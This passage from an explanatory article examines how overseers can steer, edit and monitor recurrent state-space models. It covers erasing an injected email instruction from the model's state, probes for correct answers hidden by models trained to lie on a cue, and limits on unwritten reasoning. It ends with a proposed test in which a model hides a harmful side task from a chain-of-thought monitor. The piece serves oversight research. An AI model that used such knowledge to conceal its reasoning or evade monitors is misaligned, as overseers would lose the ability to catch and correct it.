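*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (ICML 2026) describes a cruder method, which multiplies selected activations by a constant to improve a model's general performance without targeting a particular concept or behaviour.

The researchers first looked for a layer that seemed to force varied information through a small part of its parameters. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, this was layer 20 of 24. They divided its activations into 768 subspaces and kept the 668 whose values varied most as the layer updated its state. They then set each to zero in turn and measured the effect on next-word prediction. They multiplied the 435 most important subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2, using factors they had chosen on general text.

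The average gain was 8.27% across six benchmarks and seven state-space models (five according to the conference abstract). Some combinations showed no gain. On a test of finding a planted fact in a long text, the smallest Mamba improved from 84% to 92% and the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 90.4% to 94.5%.

The evidence is not entirely consistent. The largest gain reported for the small Mamba, 17.5%, is on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in a separate comparison of layers, the model scored 72.5% on IFEval both without steering and when steered at layer 20. Steering other layers lowered the score, so this comparison shows that choosing the right layer can prevent harm, but it doesn't show that steering helps.

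The "bottleneck" in the title also covers much less than the one in the argument for inspecting recurrent states. It refers to a set of activations in one layer, and information about earlier text can bypass it and reach later tokens through the states of the other 23 layers. The method rescales 590 of the 768 parts in that layer, so the set is not small within it. The results suggest that some Mamba models use one layer poorly, but they don't show that the recurrent state as a whole gives an overseer a single control.

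### Deleting what a message left behind

Removing information from the state is harder than adding a vector to steer the model. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed up to ten readable word directions from the state at every token, in all 33 blocks of the middle half. The model still gave all 37 answers it had previously got right. It may not have needed those directions, or it may have stored the same information elsewhere. By contrast, removing a single unusually large coordinate from the residual stream changed all 37 answers, but such a drastic effect is little evidence of what that coordinate represented.

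An overseer can try to delete a message from a model's state by subtracting what the message's tokens added. Writing the recurrence as a sum over tokens gives the part of a layer's state that still comes from each token's write. For Mamba-2, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the fraction of token j's write that remains at token t as γₜ/γⱼ, where γₜ is the product of the decays up to token t. Someone who logged γ and each token's write could therefore calculate that part without replaying the text.

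The edit should subtract this surviving share, not the original write. In the earlier delta-rule example, where both writes used the same key at half strength, the layer ended with 0.25 v₁kᵀ + 0.5 v₂kᵀ. Subtracting the original write, 0.5 v₁kᵀ, would leave −0.25 v₁kᵀ behind. Subtracting the surviving 0.25 v₁kᵀ leaves 0.5 v₂kᵀ, which is what the layer would hold if it had written only v₂.

Subtracting a token's writes does not restore what that token erased. In the earlier single-cell example, subtracting the second token's 0.9 from the final 2.2 leaves 1.3, but the cell would have held 2.2 if a neutral token had replaced the second one. Similarly, if the ninth email caused a layer to clear an earlier warning about transfers, subtracting the email's writes doesn't bring the warning back.

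Dropping an entry from a transformer's cache works better in this respect. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives the result for one attention head. If the head's output is o, and the dropped entry has weight aᵢ and value vᵢ, the new output is

o′ = (o − aᵢvᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

The numerator removes the entry's contribution, and the denominator rescales the remaining weights so they again sum to one. If three entries have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dropping the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The head then gives the output it would have given if the entry had never been in the cache, as long as its query and the other entries stay the same. Mamba doesn't normalise its weights, so it has no rescaling step.

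However, the remaining entries differ from those the model would have computed without the deleted message, because later entries may already contain some of its content. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) demonstrates this in a transformer. The researchers put a name in a prompt, followed by a separate passage, and kept only the cache entries for the passage. When they reused those entries and asked for the name, the model produced it for 35 of 100 names.

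Training can strengthen this effect. In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a transformer received the name of an object and then had to count, so that it couldn't write the name down. The software then removed the message from the cache. After reinforcement learning, the model could recall the object from the cache entries of the tokens it had written while the message was still visible.

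Quick repairs to the cache are also unreliable. *KVEraser* (2026) reports tests of methods for erasing one of two values planted in a text. Of the simple methods, telling the model to forget the value worked best in shorter texts, but as the texts grew longer the model increasingly gave both values, which the study calls "persistent cache contamination". Deleting the value's entries and closing the gap often led the model to give irrelevant values along with the correct one, as did recomputing a limited stretch of the text that followed. A method trained specifically for erasing did better, with only an isolated failure.

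A recurrent model has the same problem. If an instruction from the ninth email reaches layer 30 while the model is processing the tenth, the layer can store it in the tenth email's writes. Subtracting the ninth email's writes then leaves this copy in place. The convolution causes a smaller version of the problem even in the first layer. Subtraction is therefore more useful for testing whether one layer's direct record of a message affects the answer than for erasing the message.

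As with a hybrid, reliably deleting the ninth email means going back to a point before it and reprocessing everything that came after it. This is easier with a transformer that has a full cache, because the cache still holds the entries from before the email, which the email cannot have affected. A recurrent model without a saved state from before the email has to start again from the beginning of the thread.

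## Checking for concealed answers and unwritten reasoning

An overseer who can read and edit a model's memory may still have reason to distrust its output. The model may output a wrong answer even though it encodes the right one, or it may compute a plan without writing any of it down. A recurrent state could matter in both cases because it can hold an answer that never appears in the text and pass unwritten results from one token to the next.

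### Finding an answer that the model does not give

A probe that recognises correct answers could reveal that a model holds correct answers it does not output. Training such a probe requires labelled examples, and overseers can label only the questions they can check. The probe learns only from easy questions that the model answered correctly, but it must also work on harder questions and in situations where the model answers falsely.

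Paulo and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to answer falsely on cue, following a design by Mallen and Belrose (2023). They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, the transformer from their steering experiments, separately on each of eleven tasks with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

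A probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts is near 1 if it still picks out the correct answer and near 0 if it follows Bob's errors. The researchers also built an anomaly detector, which checks whether the model is processing a question unusually rather than looking for the right answer. They fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the probe outputs from every layer on the easy Alice questions. The detector scores a new question by how far its probe outputs are from the centre of that curve. The detector's AUROC measures how well this distance separates hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones.

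| Probing method | Mamba, correct answer | BTLM, correct answer | Mamba, anomaly | BTLM, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
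| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

A contrast pair is two copies of the same question, each filled in with a different one of the two answers. The methods in the last two rows use these pairs to look for a direction that separates the answers, without labels. (The study's summary table gives 0.52 for BTLM in the fourth row and 0.82 for Mamba's detector in the third, but its results for the separate tasks average 0.71 and 0.79.) The researchers tried seven methods. With each of the six in the table, the probes found the correct answer slightly more often in Mamba than in BTLM, and the detector did slightly worse on Mamba.

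The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. All six methods scored 0.97 or 0.98 on Mamba when the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative. They scored between 0.46 and 0.53, no better than guessing, on modular addition and squaring. Mamba's own answers to hard modular-addition questions scored only 0.59 even in Alice's prompts, so there was probably little correct knowledge for a probe to find. Its answers on squaring scored 0.77, so the model could partly do that task and the probes seem to have missed it.

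The probes read the residual stream, so the experiment shows that tools built for transformers also work on Mamba. It doesn't show that the recurrent state makes concealed answers easier to find. A probe on the state might do better, as Wang and Reid's state lens did with "Seattle". Paulo and colleagues suggest searching the state for hidden knowledge in future work.

The cue also makes the detector's task easier than in practice. A search for the word "Bob" would separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly, so the detector would need the sort of control probe Fatima recommends before anyone could conclude that it detects deception. The probes for the correct answer don't have this problem, because the name alone doesn't reveal the answer. But these models learned to make errors after a keyword, and a model acting to avoid detection might store the correct answer differently.

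### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read these steps for signs of a bad plan. A transformer can't reason for long without writing out steps, so this check doesn't depend entirely on the model being open about its reasoning.

At each token, information in a transformer moves up through the layers. Attention lets layer 20 use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but layer 5 has no direct access to what layer 20 computed, at this token or any earlier one. The top layer's result can get back to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads. A 32-layer transformer can do many calculations in parallel, but if a calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, much of it has to pass through the text.

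This argument covers only harmful actions that take a lot of thought. Redwood Research gives the example of a model deploying itself without authorisation inside the company that developed it, which probably requires developing and revising a strategy. Redwood accepts that models can do some harmful things with very little reasoning.

A recurrent layer seems to undermine the argument, because layer 5's state after token 1,000 depends on its state after token 999, and so on back to the start, without passing through any text. If every update could carry out a step of reasoning, the model could take 1,000 steps without writing any of them down. Garriga-Alonso's correspondent raised this worry about recurrent architectures. Whether it applies to Mamba depends on what a single update can do.

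### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses the argument in terms of a quantity that researchers can calculate. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation without a human-readable intermediate step.

One way to measure how many steps in a row a model can compute without producing anything readable is to redraw it as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of three, because the circuit adds four pairs, then two pairs, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a giant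 table of every possible input and its answer would make almost any computation look shallow. The measure counts only the depth between points that people can read, normally the tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 transformers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The bound for the smallest model is

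4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the second term is only 120, and doubling the text adds just 8 levels. A transformer that reads more text does more computation, but the longest chain in it hardly grows.

Redwood Research gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers under its own version of the measure:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

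with both logarithms rounded up. For 32 layers, a width of 2,560 and 2,048 tokens, the logarithms are 12 and 11, so the depth is

32 × (48 + 11 + 17) = 32 × 76 = 2,432

Those are the dimensions of Pythia-2.8B. Most of the formula comes from sums over the width of the model, such as those that produce the queries and keys, while log₂ length comes from the sum over earlier tokens in attention. The 17 includes 7 levels for comparing a query with a key of about 128 dimensions, and 2 because the layers that process each position separately are typically four times as wide as the residual stream. A text of a million tokens is about 500 times as long, which raises log₂ length from 11 to 20 and the depth by 12%, to 2,720.

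The two groups' figures are not comparable because Redwood Research lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only certain simple operations. Under Redwood Research's rules, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954 instead of 4,490.

### Why a linear update adds little depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows in other architectures. With L layers, T tokens and activations of D dimensions, they give these rates of growth:

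| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning as text | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds its last activations back in for C steps, instead of writing text | L C (log T + log D) |
| Model with a permanent memory that nobody can read | no limit in these terms |

In a recurrent network with L layers, T tokens and a width of D, a chain of computation can move up a layer at most L times and across to the next token at most T times. Each move adds about log D to the chain's length. With 64 layers, 100,000 tokens and a width of 2,560, the estimated maximum length is 64 × (17 + 12) = 1,856 for a transformer and (64 + 100,000) × 12, or about 1.2 million, for a recurrent network. These estimates leave out constant factors, so the ratio of about 650 is a rough guide, but it explains why the researchers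 suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures.

That calculation assumes that the model has to make the T moves one after another. With a linear update, it doesn't. Take one cell of a Mamba layer, which at each token multiplies its old content by a decay a and adds a write b. Two updates in a row give

s₂ = a₂(a₁s₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

Two successive updates have the same form as a single update, with decay a₂a₁ and write a₂b₁ + b₂. The model can therefore merge them before it has s₀.

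In the earlier three-token example, merging the second token (decay 0.5, write 1) with the third (decay 0.9, write 0.4) gives a decay of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and a write of 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 = 1.3. Applying this merged update to the state of 2 left by the first token gives 0.45 × 2 + 1.3 = 2.2, the same result as processing the tokens in order.

The same method works for a long text. One round merges neighbouring pairs of tokens, the next merges pairs of pairs, and 11 rounds cover 2,048 tokens. Each round takes two levels, a multiplication and an addition, so this adds about 22 levels to a layer. Mamba's layers still have to run in order because there are nonlinear steps between them, but a transformer's layers also have to run in order. Mamba usually generates text one token at a time, but this doesn't affect the measure, which depends on the function the model computes and not on the order in which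 the software computes it.

The delta rule is also linear in the state, but its decay is a matrix, so merging two updates means multiplying two matrices. If the keys have 128 dimensions, each entry of the product is a sum of 128 terms, which takes one level for multiplication and seven for addition. Eleven rounds of merging therefore take about 88 levels, though a better circuit might need fewer. The rule of thumb gives 76 for a whole transformer layer of width 2,560. Redwood Research lists both Mamba and the delta rule as architectures that moderately increase depth, with a somewhat larger overhead for the delta rule.

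If the layer applied a nonlinear function such as tanh to its state after every update, two updates wouldn't merge into one of the same form. No comparable shortcut would exist in general, and the model would have to process the tokens in order. At 12 levels per token, 2,048 tokens would take about 25,000 levels, ten times the depth of the transformer in the worked example, and a million tokens would take about 12 million levels. The danger in the argument against recurrence therefore comes mainly from the nonlinearity. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid the nonlinearity, since a model that must process its training text one token at a time is slow to train.

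### A test with a hidden task

A small experiment posted on an AI alignment research forum tested whether Mamba can use its state to reason without writing out the steps. The models read words such as "two", "one" and "double". In the visible task, they had to count the total number of letters in the words, modulo 5, and write down the running total after each word. In the hidden task, they had to apply the words as instructions to a second number, also modulo 5, so that "two" added two and "double" doubled it. They could write only the final result of the hidden task. Training began with a single instruction and moved to longer lists as the models mastered shorter ones.

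A four-layer Mamba did worse than a four-layer transformer, though it was expected to do better. A proposed explanation is that Mamba updates each channel of its state separately. Suppose that five channels stand for the numbers 0 to 4, and the channel for 2 is on. The instruction "double" should turn that channel off and turn on the one for 4. But the update to channel 4 depends only on the current input and on channel 4 itself, not on whether channel 2 was on.

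The model learned the hidden task after the recurrence was changed to let the channels influence one another. Removing the nonlinear function included in this change slightly improved the results, so the model had needed the mixing between channels rather than the nonlinearity. Transformers improved with depth, but they needed about three extra layers for each extra instruction, so real models may do much less silent reasoning than their layer count suggests.

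These were tiny models on one artificial task, and the author thought longer training would probably have improved them. He was also reassured that his modified recurrence would be very inefficient on current hardware. This is less reassuring now, because the delta rule mixes the dimensions of the state, and models such as Kimi K3 already use it at scale.

### What a linear update can compute

The toy result agrees with a more general proof. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that Mamba and S4, an older state-space model with a fixed update, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of levels can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits may grow wider as the input grows, and their gates can count any number of inputs. Researchers had already proved the same limit for transformers.

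Many tasks that involve keeping track of things probably lie outside this class. Suppose five people each hold a different coin and a text describes a long series of trades. To work out who ends up with which coin, a model has to combine many rearrangements of five objects, and their order matters. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can do this for series of every length. An ordinary recurrent network with a nonlinear update can do it with one layer.

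Merrill and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training models on three such problems, each with 60 possible results. In one, a model only had to add numbers modulo 60, so the order did not matter. On the other two, where order did matter, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as the sequences grew longer, while a one-layer recurrent network handled every length. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer, and never more. The recurrent state may therefore give Mamba a modest practical advantage at tracking, but it does not remove the limit.

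The proof assumes that the update is either fixed or separate for each channel. Merrill and colleagues also built a model with a linear update whose matrix depends on the input and mixes the channels. A single layer of this model learned all three problems at every length they tested. Its updates can still be combined in pairs, so the depth of the computation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A linear state can therefore track more than Mamba's without the slow, token-by-token computation that a nonlinear network needs.

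The delta rule is a restricted case of such a matrix. Suppose that a state holds two numbers, p and q, and the key is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update I − βkkᵀ replaces both numbers with their average, so the layer loses track of which was which. If a designer lets β go up to 2, the same formula gives

(p, q) → (q, p)

which is exactly a trade. A layer of this kind could follow the coins through any number of trades with one write per trade. With β between 0 and 1, as in the version described earlier, no single write can swap two entries. A small change to the permitted range of one number can thus make a real difference to what a model can track without writing it down.

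Tracking is much more limited than open-ended reasoning. In the construction Merrill and colleagues use for their proof, each possible situation has its own dimension of the state, so a layer with 128 dimensions can track a process with 128 situations. A nonlinear network with 128 on-off units can in principle distinguish 2¹²⁸ situations. The input also determines what each update does, so a layer tracking a series of trades doesn't select which trade to make.

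### When each step depends on the last

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to planning, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The text gives a starting number and then several lookup tables, one entry at a time. The model has to look up the starting number in the first table, look up that result in the second, and continue through the last table.

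They describe a model with K + 1 layers that solves this exactly for K tables, using only one number of state per layer. The first layer stores the starting number and lets through only the matching entry of the first table. The second layer stores that entry and uses it to pick one from the second table, and so on. Each dependent step needs another layer, regardless of how many tokens the model processes.

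They also prove that having fewer layers can be costly. If a model has L layers and has to handle L + 3 tables with N entries each, then

d² p ≥ c N / L³

where d is the number of values in a layer's state, p is the number of bits in each, and c is a constant. A model with too few layers needs a larger memory because it can't tell which entries will matter until it is too late to go back for them.

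The theorem sets only a loose limit for models with states as large as those in current models. If we ignore the constant and use the values for Mamba-2 2.7B (d = 655,360, p = 16 and L = 64), it rules out a solution only for tables with more than about 10¹⁸ entries. Mamba's separate cells allow a stricter version of the argument, but that would still not rule out tables with trillions of entries. Zubić and colleagues stress that the result concerns the worst case of one formal problem. A real model may fail on much smaller tables for other reasons, such as interference between stored items.

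The results on written reasoning are more useful to an overseer. If the model writes its reasoning only after it has read all the tables, the lower bound stays the same, because the reasoning can use only what is already in the state. If the model can write one token after each token it reads, a single layer with a small state is enough.

An agent that reads 30 emails and then starts to reason is in the first position, and one that takes notes as it reads is closer to the second. In Zubić and colleagues' construction, the added tokens carry the current contents of the model's memory back to its input. The model therefore gains the extra ability by passing its memory through its output, where an overseer could in principle see it. But the tokens in the proof are vectors rather than words, so an overseer might be unable to read them. The result supports monitoring only if the model has to write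 its notes as ordinary text.

### Should developers avoid recurrent models?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility of avoiding recurrence so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading its text. The researcher who ran the hidden-task experiment went further and proposed banning architectures that allow complex hidden planning, at least above a certain size, arguing that a ban is easier before anyone depends on them. Hybrid models with linear recurrent layers are already in use, so it is too late to ban those layers before anyone depends on them.

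The opposing view is that this kind of recurrence is almost harmless. Mamba's updates can be merged, its depth grows slowly, it has the same theoretical limit as a transformer, and it did worse than a transformer on the one hidden task designed to exploit recurrence. For Mamba itself, this view is the stronger one. A general rule against recurrence would forbid a design that adds little silent reasoning, yet a transformer with no recurrent state could add far more by feeding its own activations back in. After 1,000 such steps, its depth would be 1,000 times that of a single pass.

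The case is weaker for delta-rule models. Redwood Research reports that Kimi K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and calls this "somewhat concerning" for monitoring. It considers the model less worrying than one that got the same depth by stacking layers, presumably because merging two linear updates is much simpler than running a whole layer. Redwood describes Kimi K3 as an edge case for its measure.

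The measure can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has unusual depth, but 12,200 levels of it come from a routine that runs twice in each of 61 layers and repeatedly rescales a small table. Each run handles only 16 numbers from earlier layers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't contain any reasoning. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in its definition and hopes for a version that gives more weight to chains that do more computation. Such a version would probably also lower the figure for Kimi K3, though nobody yet knows by how much.

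It is uncertain how much a moderate increase in depth matters. Based on the growth of openly available transformers, Redwood Research expects depth to double every three to four years, so an architecture that doubled it would add several years' growth at once. The same analysis says that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research thinks Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have made it harder to monitor, but the cause is unclear. If greater depth did contribute, even the moderate increase from delta-rule layers would deserve attention.

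Low depth also doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is honest or even legible. Redwood Research counts a token as readable if the model first learned to produce ordinary language at that point and still uses the same vocabulary in roughly the same way. A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during later training therefore doesn't raise the measured depth. Redwood chose this rule so that a company can calculate a model's depth before training it.

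For these reasons, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the depth of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, with checks by outside experts. It also asks for a published policy on architectures that could allow more unwritten reasoning, and for tests of how well monitoring works in practice.

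In one of the proposed tests, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete the side task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. The testers begin with a simple instruction, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide the side task. Running this test on a transformer, a Mamba hybrid and a delta-rule hybrid of similar size and training would directly measure how well each model hides the side task, whereas the theory can only give a bound. If the hybrids hid it no better than the transformer after the same amount of fine-tuning, an overseer would have good reason to treat their recurrent layers as a minor risk.
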